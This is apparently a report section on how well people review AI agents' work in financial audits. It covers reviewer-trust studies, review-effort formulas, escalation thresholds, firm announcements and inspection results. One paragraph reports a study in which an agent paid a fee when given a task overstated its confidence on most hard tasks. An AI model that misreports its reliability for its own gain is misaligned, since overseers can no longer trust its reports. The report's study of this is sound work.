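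Familiarity with AI seems to increase trust in it, at least among managers of audited companies. The Wisconsin School of Business described an experiment in which managers responded to an auditor's recommendation about the value of a patent, supported by evidence from either an AI system or a person. Managers whose companies used AI accepted an amount nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommendation when the evidence came from AI. Managers at other companies trusted AI almost as much as a person. The managers were deciding whether to accept an adjustment to their own accounts, so their reactions are only indirect evidence about auditors. Companies that use AI may also differ from others in ways that affect trust.

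### The students who kept what the agent wrote

The most detailed evidence of people accepting an agent's work comes from a different kind of audit. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students, most of whom had never done such testing, to test a shopping chatbot for harmful or misleading answers. Each student worked alone for 12 minutes and with AI agents for 12 minutes, and the researchers varied which came first.

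One agent suggested messages that might provoke a bad answer. When the conversation ended, a second agent named the type of failure and rated its severity, and a third drafted a report. The student could change any of this before submitting.

| Measure | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the chatbot | 248 | 310 |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Different strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
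| Share of messages rated high or critical severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

The agents clearly helped the students find failures, but the students seldom changed the agents' conclusions. The second agent reported a failure for 275 of the 310 messages, and the students kept its category in 264 of those cases (96%) and its severity rating in 222 (81%). They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without edits.

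High agreement with the agent would be fine if the agent was right, but some students thought it wasn't and complained that it flagged harmless conversations. The figures give this complaint some support. Only 51 of the 310 messages counted as successful attacks, so at least 224 of the agent's 275 flags were on messages not counted as successful attacks. The two measures may define failure differently, and some of those flags were probably valid. Even so, the students seem to have accepted many doubtful flags.

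The students used the first agent more selectively. Of the 71 students, 21 used none of its suggestions, 33 used only its suggestions, and 17 mixed them with their own. They had to decide each time which message to choose, but could accept a finished report with a click. One student told Park and colleagues that they had not spent much time thinking about the reports they produced with AI.

The study measured how often people agreed with the agent, not how many errors they missed, so it does not provide a detection rate. The students also had little time. They had no professional duty or licence to lose, so a senior auditor has stronger reasons to be careful. But a senior with a tight budget and 25 completed rows faces the same choice between accepting a finished answer and spending time on a new one.

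### Why both reactions occur

The Dutch auditors had years of experience, knew that AI had shaped the advice, and had just been thinking about a skill they lacked. The American students were beginners using a tool that had already filled in the answer. The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these conditions mattered most, but they suggest when each problem is more likely.

An auditor is probably more likely to dismiss AI output when it challenges their expertise, especially on a question of judgement. They are more likely to accept it uncritically when the work is routine, the output looks complete and disagreeing takes effort. In the same audit, a senior might approve 25 matched sales after barely looking at them and then reject the agent's one awkward question about a contract. General advice to trust the agent more, or less, would improve one of these decisions and worsen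 the other.

Reviewers need a reason to trust some results more than others. Telling them the agent's measured error rate for each type of document might provide one, but none of the experiments described here tested this.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Writing about one's strengths is the only remedy here that researchers tested on auditors using AI-based advice. It reduced excessive distrust. Peecher and his colleagues also suggest that firms say "skill building" instead of "upskilling", which can imply that staff lack something. That is a reasonable guess about how to apply the result, but the experiments did not compare the two terms.

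The experiments described here don't show how much it helps when reviewers form their own view, as the FRC suggests. Carrasco's result offers some indirect support, because reviewers who had first done similar work caught more mechanical errors. But doing similar work beforehand is different from answering the same question before seeing the agent's answer.

A senior could try the FRC's idea with little effort by reading the shipping dates for five sales from the carrier's records before opening the agent's table. This would expose a mistake that the agent repeats on every row, but it would be much less likely to reveal a single wrong date among the other 20.

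Carrasco also found that staff auditors did better when a high-ranking auditor was physically present, which suggests that attention depends partly on whether anyone else seems to care about the review. The experiment did not involve AI, and physical presence may be hard to arrange when teams work remotely.

### The experiment that is missing

No one appears to have published an experiment that gives auditors workpapers prepared by an agent, with errors the researchers already know about, and counts how many of the errors they find. Measuring how well auditors review an agent's work would require such an experiment. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments on a related question. They predict that automation will make auditors less motivated and worsen their judgement in a later task. If so, some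 of the harm would occur outside the agent's workpaper, and reviewing that workpaper could not reveal it.

Without a direct measurement, it is uncertain whether reviewers find more or fewer errors in an agent's workpaper than in a person's. They might find more because they are suspicious of the agent's work and because the agent can link each value to a source. They might find fewer because the writing is fluent, the errors are unfamiliar and nobody on the team has opened the documents.

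In the earlier calculation, audit risk is 8.4% if a reviewer catches 39% of what the agent missed. Other rates are plausible, and the risk would rise to 9.8% if the reviewer caught only 20% and fall to 5.8% if the reviewer caught 75%. The 39% comes from three errors planted in one workpaper, so a firm that uses it for an agent's sales test is assuming that the same rate applies there.

A useful experiment could take workpapers in which auditors have already identified the errors, such as those from *FinancialAuditBench*, and tell half the reviewers that a junior had prepared them. Any difference between the groups would then come from the label alone. To learn whether agents' errors are harder to find than people's, the researchers would also need workpapers that juniors had really prepared. Some workpapers should contain no errors, so that the researchers could count how often distrustful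 reviewers change something that was right.

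## Calculating how much review is needed

The benchmarks give rough error rates for agents, and the experiments give rough detection rates for reviewers. With both numbers, a firm can estimate how much of an agent's work people must check to bring errors down to a chosen level. If a reviewer picks items at random, corrects every error they find and adds no new ones, then:

residual error rate = *e* × (1 − *c* × *d*)

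Here *e* is the agent's error rate, *c* is the share of the work reviewed and *d* is the reviewer's detection rate (not the *d* of the earlier detection risk formula). The product *c* × *d* is the share of all errors that review removes. Rearranging the formula gives the amount of review a target requires:

*c* × *d* = 1 − target ÷ *e*

The table uses failure rates from the tests by Huang and colleagues and a 5% target chosen only for illustration. The last two columns use an assumed detection rate of 70%, which is higher than most experiments have found.

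| Work | Failure rate before review | *c* × *d* needed | Share to review | Failure rate after full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal-entry completeness, average of eleven models | 5.5% | 0.09 | 13% | 1.6% |
| All workpapers, Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.8% | 0.84 | Target out of reach | 9.2% |
| Revenue, average of eleven models | 92.4% | 0.95 | Target out of reach | 27.7% |

In the second and third rows, more review alone cannot reach the target, because the reviewer already checks everything. Full review meets the target only if the agent's error rate is no higher than the target divided by (1 − *d*). That limit is 16.7% for a reviewer who finds 70% of errors and 8.2% for one who finds 39%. Above it, the firm needs a better agent, a better way of reviewing, or people to do the work instead. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling, calls this problem nonsampling risk. An auditor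 can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material misstatement.

A workpaper can fail because of one minor detail, so the 9.2% is not the chance of a material misstatement or a wrong audit opinion. The table overstates how often review fixes workpapers with several errors, because the experiments measured how often reviewers find a single error. At a 70% detection rate, a reviewer would fully correct a workpaper with two independent errors only 49% of the time.

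### How long to spend on each item

The formula treats the detection rate as fixed, but a reviewer who takes longer usually finds more. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this with an equation from search theory. In this equation, each extra minute adds less to the chance of finding an error than the minute before. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, a reviewer has a 63% chance of finding it within five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen.

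In Lijo's example, an error takes ten minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and costs 600 minutes if it gets through. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 0.85% of drafts are wrong, which is 5 ÷ (600 − 10). Above that level, the checking time that minimises the total cost is:

minutes of checking = 5 × ln(error rate ÷ 0.85%)

This gives about 9 minutes of review per draft at an error rate of 5.5% and 18 minutes at 30.8%. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts are still wrong after review. A more accurate agent saves the reviewer time but does not reduce the errors that get through, until it is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile.

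The model's diminishing returns are realistic for auditing, but its assumption that a reviewer will eventually find any error is not. Someone who compares an agent's receivables table with the client's own cash report will never discover that the bank statement differs, however long they look. Under the model, a reviewer can also skip checking when it costs more than it saves, whereas auditing standards require review of the team's work. An audit firm could use the model to decide how deep a review should go, but not to justify skipping it.

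The person who decides how carefully to check may also lose little if an error gets through. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies a worker who can do a task by hand, use AI and check it, or use AI without checking. The worker chooses the option that best balances their own effort against their own reward for success. A small change in the worker's skill or the AI's accuracy can make the worker switch abruptly from one option to another. A better AI can lower the quality of the work, because people who are poor at spotting errors stop doing the task by hand.

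This describes a senior auditor on a tight budget fairly well, since the firm and investors bear most of the cost if revenue is wrong. However, the model assumes that a worker who finds an error redoes the task uninfluenced by the AI's answer, whereas a senior is more likely to correct one cell and leave the rest. The model also has not been properly tested. The paper applies it to 38 diagnostic cases read by one clinician, to show how a firm could estimate the inputs.

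In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks an agent is ten times as accurate as it is can save about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but the extra errors turn that saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who underestimates the agent's accuracy by the same factor loses only 7 minutes. A firm that is unsure of the error rate should therefore assume a high one.

Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer that checked figures against company filings. The true error rate was 30%. When the instructions stated the true rate, no wrong figures remained in the briefs. When they stated 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and nine briefs kept a wrong figure. The experiment did not include human reviewers, but an outdated error rate on a firm's certificate could mislead them in the same way.

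### Checking the riskiest items

Random selection wastes effort if the reviewer knows where errors are likely. For example, an agent might read 1,000 delivery notes and get 100 wrong, misreading 60 of the 200 handwritten notes and 40 of the 800 typed ones. The reviewer has time to check 200 notes and finds 70% of the errors in them. A random selection would include about 20 errors, of which the reviewer would find 14, leaving 8.6% of the 1,000 notes wrong. By checking the handwritten notes instead, the reviewer would find 42 errors and leave 5.8% wrong.

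For risk-based selection, *c* in the formula becomes the share of the *errors* in the reviewed items. In this example, it rises from 20% to 60% without extra work. An auditor would also prioritize large amounts, because a misread date matters more on a $2 million sale than on a $2,000 one.

The improvement depends on knowing which items are risky. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on scientific discovery with AI, shows why no single rule for dividing review effort works in every case. The best division depends on how quickly the chance of a correct answer changes from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and a firm has to measure that rate for its own agent and documents.

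With risk-based selection, the reviewer also learns nothing about the typed notes, much as testing the contracts chosen by the tool in the FRC's example reveals little about the rejected ones. If the reviewer checked 150 handwritten notes and 50 random typed ones, they would correct about 33 errors, nine fewer than with risk-based selection, and leave 6.7% of the notes wrong. But they would have some chance of noticing if the agent had started to misread typed notes too.

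### Letting the agent choose what to escalate

An agent could also choose the items for review by estimating how likely it is to be right and escalating the doubtful ones. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the cheapest rule. The agent should escalate when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a check, which means whenever its chance of being right is below:

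1 − (cost of a check ÷ cost of an error)

If a check takes three minutes and an error wastes an hour, the agent should escalate every item on which its confidence is below 95%. If an error wastes ten hours, the threshold rises to 99.5%. The rule assumes that the reviewer always gets the escalated item right, which does not suit auditing. If the reviewer catches only 70% of errors, escalation is worth less, and the first threshold falls to about 93%.

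A more serious problem is that the agent's estimate may be wrong. If its estimates are ten percentage points too high, an agent with a 95% threshold will not escalate until its true chance of being right falls below 85%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini tended to escalate only when its accuracy was below about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same developer, tended to escalate when its accuracy was below about 91%. A firm that switches to a cheaper model could therefore change the number of escalations without intending to.

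Coding agents have done even worse at judging finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents estimated the chance that code written by the same model would work. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of tasks but predicted 77%. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher. If audit agents behaved the same way and people reviewed only work with a confidence below 70%, 62% of the errors would never be reviewed. A reviewer who found 70% of the rest would remove only 27% of all errors.

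Subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would not solve this, because the agents were almost as confident about failures as about successes. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a milder problem, in which stated confidence was too high but still useful for ranking tasks. Neither paper covers auditing, so a firm would have to test whether its own agent's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Asking the estimating agent to look for faults may help, as this reduced the share of failures with high confidence from 72% to 45% in tests by Kaddour and colleagues.

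An agent may also overstate its confidence when it benefits from doing so. In a simplified experiment in *The Confidence Game* (2026), an agent had access to its true chance of success and earned a fee if the user gave it the task. It still reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks. A firm could create a similar incentive by measuring an agent on how rarely it escalates.

### Errors that build up over several steps

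If errors are independent, an agent that is 99% accurate at each step will complete ten steps without an error about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). At 95% per step, the figure falls to 60%. Because errors build up over the steps, it is better to place control points early. According to the FRC, this also reduces the number of steps the agent has to repeat.

A check can catch only the mistakes the agent has already made, so an early check can leave more errors than a late one. If an agent performs ten steps, each 99% reliable, a single check that detects 70% of errors leaves 7.6% of the work wrong when done after the third step and 2.9% when done at the end.

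The early check is better if most errors occur early and are easier to see at that stage. Take the earlier example of an agent that misreads 6% of dates and gets another 1% of comparisons wrong. A reviewer who compares the extracted dates with the shipping records might catch 90% of the misread dates, leaving about 1.6% of all rows wrong. If the same reviewer checked the finished workpaper instead, they might catch only 30% of the misread dates and 70% of the faulty comparisons, leaving about 4.5% wrong. These detection rates are invented, but a firm could measure its own with seeded errors.

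Results from software development also favour well-timed checks over frequent ones. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a second AI model checked a coding agent's steps. Checks in the closing phase covered 4% of the steps, and the agent completed 76.6% of its tasks. Checks at every fifth step covered 21%, and the agent completed 75.0%. The difference is small and may not carry over to audits. A coding agent can often run its finished program to see whether it works, but no such test exists for a workpaper.

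### Adding a second reviewer

Two reviewers who each find 70% of errors would together find 91% if the second also caught 70% of the errors the first missed. For the workpapers with a 30.8% failure rate, that would leave 2.8% wrong and meet the 5% target. But an error that one person overlooks is often hard for others to see too. If the second reviewer finds only 30% of what the first missed, the two together find 79% and leave 6.5% wrong. To reach the target, the second reviewer would have to catch at least 46% of the errors the first missed.

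A firm should therefore choose a second reviewer who is likely to notice different errors, even if that person finds fewer in total. A senior and a manager may be a good pair because they tend to notice different errors. Two people with the same training and checklist are more likely to miss the same things. The second reviewer's detection rate may also fall if they know somebody has already approved the work.

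AI reviewers can share the same weaknesses. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict, before work on the coding tasks began, whether an attempt would succeed. The models agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct, so their agreement was no reason to skip a human check. Extra AI reviewers also added little in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), where agents solved 62.7% of tasks with one reviewer, 64.4% with two and 65.8% with four.

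### When a test flags more than people can examine

An agent can compare every sale with its shipping record, but people still have to investigate the mismatches. For example, a company might have 40,000 sales, of which 400 are wrong. If the agent flags 90% of the wrong sales and 2% of the correct ones, the auditors receive 1,152 flags, of which 360 are real errors. Investigating every flag would take 96 hours at five minutes each.

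If the team has only 20 hours, it can investigate 240 flags. If the flags are chosen at random, they would include about 75 real errors, or 19% of the total. The agent has tested the whole population, but the team's time still limits how many errors it can confirm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about software teams, whose review capacity does not grow when their agents write more code.

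The auditors could make the agent less sensitive, so that it raises fewer flags but misses more errors. They could also group the flags by cause. If 600 of the mismatches came from one carrier that writes the day before the month, someone could confirm this in a random sample and have the agent correct the date format for the whole group. The agent would then have to rerun the comparison, because a few of those 600 sales might also have shipped in the wrong year.

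### How many items to check before trusting an agent

All these calculations require an error rate for the agent, which a firm can estimate by checking a random sample of its output. If 5% of an agent's items were wrong, the chance of finding no errors among 59 random items would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. If all 59 are correct, the firm can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, it needs a sample of 299 items without an error. The required sample size is roughly three divided by the error rate the firm wants to rule out.

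The firm should fix the sample size in advance. If it allows one error, it needs 93 items to support the same 5% limit. It should not start with 59, find an error and keep adding items until the result looks good.

An agent with a true error rate of 2% would produce a clean sample of 59 items only 30% of the time. In the best area in *FinancialAuditBench*, 5.5% of workpapers failed, and at that rate 59 workpapers in a row would pass less than 4% of the time. A sample of whole workpapers is therefore more likely to confirm that an agent needs review than to justify reducing it.

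The sample sizes of 59 and 299 are also based on the assumption that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 70% of errors, 59 apparently clean items support an error rate below about 7%, and the firm needs 85 items to support one below 5%. According to AS 2315, a larger sample reduces the risk that the selection is unrepresentative. It does not help the auditor recognise an error in a document they have examined. For this kind of sample, the firm should have someone redo each item from the source documents without seeing the agent's answer.

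### When a clean sample is no longer valid

A sample supports conclusions only about the agent and the kind of work it came from, so a model update or a change in reasoning effort makes the sample out of date. The FRC also lists a materially different use and the passage of time among the reasons to certify a tool again.

Results may not carry over between clients either, because their documents differ. A firm could pool samples from many clients, but the items would no longer be independent, because an agent that misreads one client's form will probably misread it on every row. Statisticians adjust for this by reducing the effective sample size:

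effective sample = number of items ÷ (1 + (items per client − 1) × correlation)

If errors at the same client have a correlation of 0.2, 60 items from three clients are equivalent to only 12.5 independent items. If all 60 were correct, they would support an upper limit of roughly 21% on the error rate, compared with 5% for 60 independent items. Three clients are also too few to estimate the correlation well, so a firm should sample a few items from many clients. Lijo acknowledges the same weakness in his experiment, where 140 briefs without an error gave an upper limit of 2.1%. The briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings, so the true limit is probably higher.

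A related method, from *Who Should Verify?* (2026), calculates how many verified answers a team needs before it can choose between several AI reviewers or decide to use none. It guarantees that the chosen option will fall short of the best one by no more than a stated number of correct answers. This guarantee is similarly restricted, and covers only a fixed batch of items. An audit team could use the method for this year's contracts at one client, but would need new evidence to extend the result to another client.

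After updating an agent, a firm can run the new version on documents that people have already checked and review only the answers that differ from the verified ones, rather than repeating all the human checking. This would quickly show whether the update had made the agent worse at familiar work. For a client whose documents look different, someone still has to check a new sample by hand.

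## What firms, inspections and known failures show

To use these calculations on live audits, a firm would need to know how often its agents are wrong and how many of their errors its reviewers catch. The four largest firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, have talked a lot publicly about their agents but do not appear to have published either figure. The public evidence is mostly product announcements, interviews with the executives in charge of the products, and regulators' findings about audits in general.

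### Agents in use and agents announced

In April 2026 EY began putting agents into EY Canvas, the software that 130,000 of its staff use on 160,000 audits a year, according to EY (2026). The first agents mainly help manage the audit by assigning tasks, requesting information, drafting review notes and summarising what the audit file contains on a subject, as reported in Accounting Today's *EY embeds AI agents into audits*.

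EY said that agents for junior auditors' evidence work would follow within the year. They would reconcile documents to external evidence and help draft standard workpapers. In August, the journalist Christopher Alkan still described them in ACCA's magazine as due later in 2026. It is unclear whether EY has released them. It does not appear to have announced a release, and its July quality report, *How can a high-quality audit deliver confidence from complexity?* (2026), describes its agents only in general terms. So even if AI is now part of every phase of the audit, as EY claims, people may still be matching all the invoices and shipping records in the sales test.

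PwC seems to have started this kind of work earlier. According to Bloomberg Tax's *EY Arms Auditors With AI as Firm Aims to Sustain Quality Gains* (2025), its auditors began using a planning tool in August 2025 that takes in the previous year's records and updates the client's risks. The article says other agents already supported PwC's tests of controls and financial statements. In April 2026 Shawn Panson, who leads PwC's audit transformation in the United States, said that tools which could read only PDFs six months earlier could now handle 30 types of data and match two sets of records. CFO Brew's *How AI is reshaping the audit* reports his claim but does not give the number of audits that use these tools or how often the matches are right.

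| Firm | In use | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| EY | Task assignment, client requests, review notes, file summaries (April 2026) | Reconciling documents to outside evidence and drafting workpapers (2026); support for all audit activities (by 2028) |
| PwC | Planning tool (August 2025); support for testing controls and financial statements (by October 2025) | AI in the whole audit process, for calendar 2026 audits |
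| KPMG | Agents for routine tasks (2025) | Analysis of all transactions in place of sampling |
| Deloitte | Generative AI for drafting accounting memos and checking figures in financial statements (by July 2025); Zora, an agent platform (launched 2025) | More agents in the audit workflow |

Newer firms can build the audit around the software from the start. Oath CPAs connects directly to clients' accounting systems, bank systems and document stores, and tests every transaction, according to The Daily Upside's *Christina Ho Has Questions About Your Audit Bill*. It does this work after each monthly or quarterly close, whereas a traditional firm does much of it around year-end. Its direct bank connection could make its evidence stronger.

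### What the firms say people review

All four large firms say that people remain responsible, but they describe people's role differently. Michel Porter, EY's global assurance analytics leader, says in Accounting Today's *EY leverages AI for audit* (2026) that EY tests its agents before release and then has a human preparer and reviewer check their work. That sounds close to the arrangement in which the person who runs the agent signs as preparer. Sebastian Stöckle, KPMG's global head of AI for audit, told Alkan that the auditor's role was moving from carrying out the work to steering, reviewing and critically assessing it.

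Will Bible, who leads digital audit products at Deloitte, told a PCAOB advisory group in April 2026 that auditors must still review the AI's output. He also doubted that the tools could evaluate anomalies yet. At the same meeting, Panson said PwC pilots each tool before release, runs daily measurements on it, and lets users look up what it did at any point in time, CFO Brew reported.

These are the firms' own claims, and the firms don't state how much of the agents' work people review. A senior who reviews "the output" of the sales test might open all 25 shipping records or read only the conclusion. PwC's record of past actions would show which files the agent opened, but only to a reviewer who checks it. The daily measurements could show that a model has become less accurate, but they don't measure how carefully anyone reads its work.

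Claims about speed are no easier to interpret. Porter estimates that AI accelerates EY's audit and assurance work by 125% to 150%. If he means that staff get 2.25 to 2.5 times as much done in an hour, a ten-hour task now takes four to four and a half hours. Accounting Today does not explain how he made the estimate or whether it includes time spent reviewing and correcting the AI's output. Auditors would also finish sooner if they stopped opening the shipping records, so a gain in speed does not show that they are still checking the evidence.

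Extra work for senior staff may offset some of the time saved. ICAEW, the English accountancy body, warned in *Are businesses expecting too much of AI* that senior auditors could spend more time on remedial work to make up for the AI's shortcomings and the lack of junior staff. This prediction is based on what firms told ICAEW. The extra work would matter most at firms that cut junior hiring before they knew how much correction the agents' work needed.

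### The dispute over machines checking machines

Christina Ho, Oath's chief assurance officer and a former PCAOB board member, wants what she calls "machine checking machine", with a person involved in the process and accountable for the result. Her argument starts from the view that clients should pay less if AI makes auditors more efficient. Oath charges 25% less than traditional firms.

The saving from using AI agents depends on people examining less of the work by hand. Suppose a client has 40,000 transactions and a person needs one minute to check the agent's result on each. Checking them all would take 667 hours, probably far longer than it used to take to test a sample by hand. A firm that has agents test every transaction can therefore rarely afford to have a person check every result.

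Ho wants to keep some people involved in audits. She told The Daily Upside that her biggest worries about Oath's approach include invented output and automation bias, and that she doesn't expect an audit ever to consist of pushing a button. At Oath, the partner who signs the opinion must be a certified public accountant, and she requires the same qualification of senior "accounting engineers", who carry out audits and build the technology. She also suggests that software can prompt staff to check particular items instead of giving them a finished answer. This would be runtime oversight of selected items, and it could work well if the software chose the right ones.

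The weak part of her proposal is the machine that does the checking. In *FinancialAuditBench*, the best reviewing agent left 38% of workpapers with at least one failed check. Making a person accountable for the opinion gives that person a reason to look for the remaining errors, but no help in finding them. Oath does not appear to have published the error rates of its agents or of the machines that check them. Without those numbers, an outsider cannot tell whether the lower price comes from doing the same checks more cheaply or from doing fewer of them.

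The large firms' position is closer to Ho's than it sounds. KPMG also wants to replace samples with whole populations, and Bible expects auditors to receive more and more data. If a person at these firms reviews only the exceptions, the machine's result stands for every transaction it did not flag, much as it would at Oath. Bible's practical reason for caution was that few companies have full populations of good, reliable external evidence. Without such evidence, a second machine would only repeat the first one's comparison of the client's own records.

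Ho sells cheaper audits and so has a financial interest in persuading finance chiefs that their current auditor charges too much. The large firms have a financial interest in keeping the savings. EY told Accounting Today that clients were not demanding lower fees, and argued that AI is expensive and that clients' own use of it makes audits more complex. Human review also helps a firm that charges by the hour justify its price.

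That last incentive may soon weaken. Paul Goodhew, who leads innovation in EY's audit business, told Alkan that he expects pricing to move away from hourly rates towards factors such as risk, complexity and value. Under a fixed price, every extra hour a senior spends opening shipping records reduces the firm's profit. A firm that promises thorough human review today could then find that harder to deliver, even if its agents were no more accurate.

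Others expect human work to shrink as the tools improve, but don't propose a particular model. Bible said the human role in evaluating anomalies and primary evidence was not under challenge "at this moment" but that this could change. Panson called Bible's account of the workforce "today's answer" and said PwC had reduced entry-level hiring by a couple of percentage points. He was talking about jobs and did not predict how much review would remain. EY, which wants AI to support the whole audit by 2028, says its people will still form their own expectations, review outputs and challenge anomalies.

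Marc Welters, who chairs Norea, the Dutch association of IT auditors, told Alkan that it matters whether the entire process is sufficiently controlled, with adequate human oversight and validation, as well as whether an individual output is reliable. Norea's members examine automated processes for a living, so they could expect more work if firms took this view. His point still applies to an agent that handles thousands of items, because nobody can recheck them all. But a firm can rely on the process only if it measures how well the process works, and in 2025 the FRC found that the largest British firms were not yet doing this.

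### The FRC's 2025 review of how firms approve and monitor tools

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest British firms (the Big Four, BDO and Forvis Mazars) certify automated tools for audits. All six tested whether a tool worked as intended and produced reliable output before approving it centrally. However, some had no formal written policy, and some exempted tools that only a few audit teams used, which left those teams to do the testing.

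Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations or restrictions on its use in their certification templates. The others said they told users through training and guidance where relevant. If a firm has learned that an agent misreads handwritten delivery notes, the senior reviewing the agent's work needs to know that when choosing which rows to check, and may not remember it from a training session the previous spring.

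Firms often piloted a tool before releasing it, and some said they might do so on lower-risk audits. This protects investors while the tool is new, but the firm may learn little about how the tool will perform on the large, untidy clients where it will later be used. To find out, the firm would have to keep measuring the tool's performance after release.

The main gap was in monitoring. The FRC found that the firms did no formal monitoring to quantify a tool's effect on audit quality, and tracked usage mainly for licensing. Usage figures don't measure whether teams that used a tool missed fewer misstatements than teams that worked by hand.

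The FRC's review covered automated tools of every kind, including data analytics that firms had used for years. It found that all six firms tested tools before release and were developing ways to monitor usage and the effect on quality. Scottish Financial News therefore overstated the findings with its headline, "Major accounting firms using AI without quality oversight". Since the review, PwC and EY have described continuous monitoring of their AI models, and EY's includes checks for drift, a gradual change in how a model performs. Such monitoring fills part of the gap, but it would not show whether the audits improved, because that also depends on what the reviewers did with the output.

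### EY's 5% and what inspections measure

When the PCAOB inspects an audit, its most serious published finding is that the firm signed its opinion without sufficient appropriate evidence. Newspapers and firms call the share of inspected audits with this finding the deficiency rate. Results for the 2025 inspections came out on 13 August 2026. Flook reported in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* that the Big Four's combined rate fell to 8%, from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023.

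| Firm | Deficiency rate, 2025 inspections |
|---|---|
| Deloitte | 5% |
| EY | 5% |
| PwC | 9% |
| KPMG | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 33% |
| BDO | 34% |

EY's rate had been 28% a year earlier. The firm credited the change to a $1 billion investment in technology and people, including wider use of AI. If that were right, the result would be the best available evidence that AI and human review work well together on live audits.

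EY's lower deficiency rate is poor evidence about agents because EY began releasing them globally in April 2026, after the year of the inspections. Richard Jackson, EY's chief technology officer for the Americas, told Bloomberg Tax that even the benefits of the AI tools EY introduced in 2025 would appear in future inspection cycles. He also gave other reasons for the better results, above all a more consistent way of working across regions and sectors. EY had set up central teams for difficult accounting, moved more than two-thirds of its work to before the client's year-end, and dropped some clients. Any of these changes could lower the deficiency rate without AI, and dropping clients could lower it without improving any audits.

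In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, doubts that all four firms improved so much at once. He calculates that the combined rate would have been between 14% and 17% if the earlier trend had continued. Over the same period, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The four reports were dated across nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer thinks the board may have removed findings after some firms objected.

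Kramer calls this speculation, and because the law keeps the process confidential, the public may not be able to check it directly. But firms may share unpublished information about their inspection findings with a client's audit committee, the board members who oversee the audit, and Kramer thinks Congress could also obtain answers. The high rates at BDO and Grant Thornton suggest that the regulator has not stopped finding fault altogether, but they don't rule out Kramer's suspicion that any leniency favoured the largest firms.

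Even a rigorous inspection would reveal little about the review of agents' work. The PCAOB selects some audits at random and others because they look risky, so the deficiency rate is not an estimate for all of a firm's audits. It also doesn't try to find every deficiency in the audits it selects, according to its *2026 Inspection Procedures*. It publishes criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to fix them within 12 months, according to its report on Deloitte (PCAOB, 2026). The PCAOB could therefore have told a firm that its seniors were approving agents' workpapers without reading them, and the public would not learn of it if the firm fixed the problem in time.

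Inspectors may also not yet know what to look for. The PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, said in April 2026 that the organisation had "just started thinking about" training inspectors on AI and that the firms were ahead. According to CFO Brew, PwC tells the PCAOB when it has used AI tools on an audit and has demonstrated the tools to inspectors. This helps, but it means inspectors are learning about a tool from the firm they are inspecting.

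The British results have been steadier. According to the audit think tank CPIA (2026), the FRC judged that 79% of the 116 audits it inspected needed no more than limited improvement, the same share as the year before, and the number needing significant improvement fell from ten to three. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) found that better quality systems at the largest firms did not always lead to consistently good audits. The regulator still found problems in areas that need significant judgement and strong challenge of the client, such as revenue, inventory and the valuation of assets. Agents that match documents would help in these areas mainly by freeing staff time, and only if firms let staff spend that time on judgement and challenge.

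In 2025, EY also inspected more than 1,400 of its own 160,000 audits, or about 1%. It says the results show that its new approach has improved quality, but EY decides both how to grade the audits and what to publish. The new approach included new methods and standardised documents as well as AI, so the results don't isolate the effect of AI.

### Where audits and agents have failed

In the latest year, the FRC dealt with 16 matters through Constructive Engagement, a process for resolving less serious cases without a full investigation. The most common weaknesses were in quality control procedures (nine cases), journal-entry testing (seven) and revenue recognition (four), according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *Financial Reporting Council Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026). Common causes included inadequate guidance and training, too little challenge of managers, and poor documentation.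 The FRC's remedies included having firms increase supervision.

Journal-entry risk testing and revenue were also two of the three areas in which agents did worst in *FinancialAuditBench*. People and agents may find the same work hard. If so, human reviewers are least reliable where agents most need review. The overlap could also arise because regulators inspect these areas most closely. Four or seven cases are too few to tell which explanation is right, and the counts do not measure how often firms do this work correctly.

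A failure that began with an agent would be hard to identify from such figures, because they show which part of the audit went wrong but not who or what prepared the workpaper. To trace the cause, an investigator would need the agent's record of the files it opened, the model version, and some evidence of what the reviewer looked at before signing.

Companies outside auditing have been more open about their agents' mistakes, at least in surveys. EY and the research firm Oxford Economics asked 1,754 senior business and government leaders about their organisations' agents. According to EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), 99% reported at least one problem or near miss in the past year that required someone to step in or put something right. The figure includes wrong actions that the organisation blocked in time, and the survey did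 not measure severity, so a single trivial near miss was enough to count.

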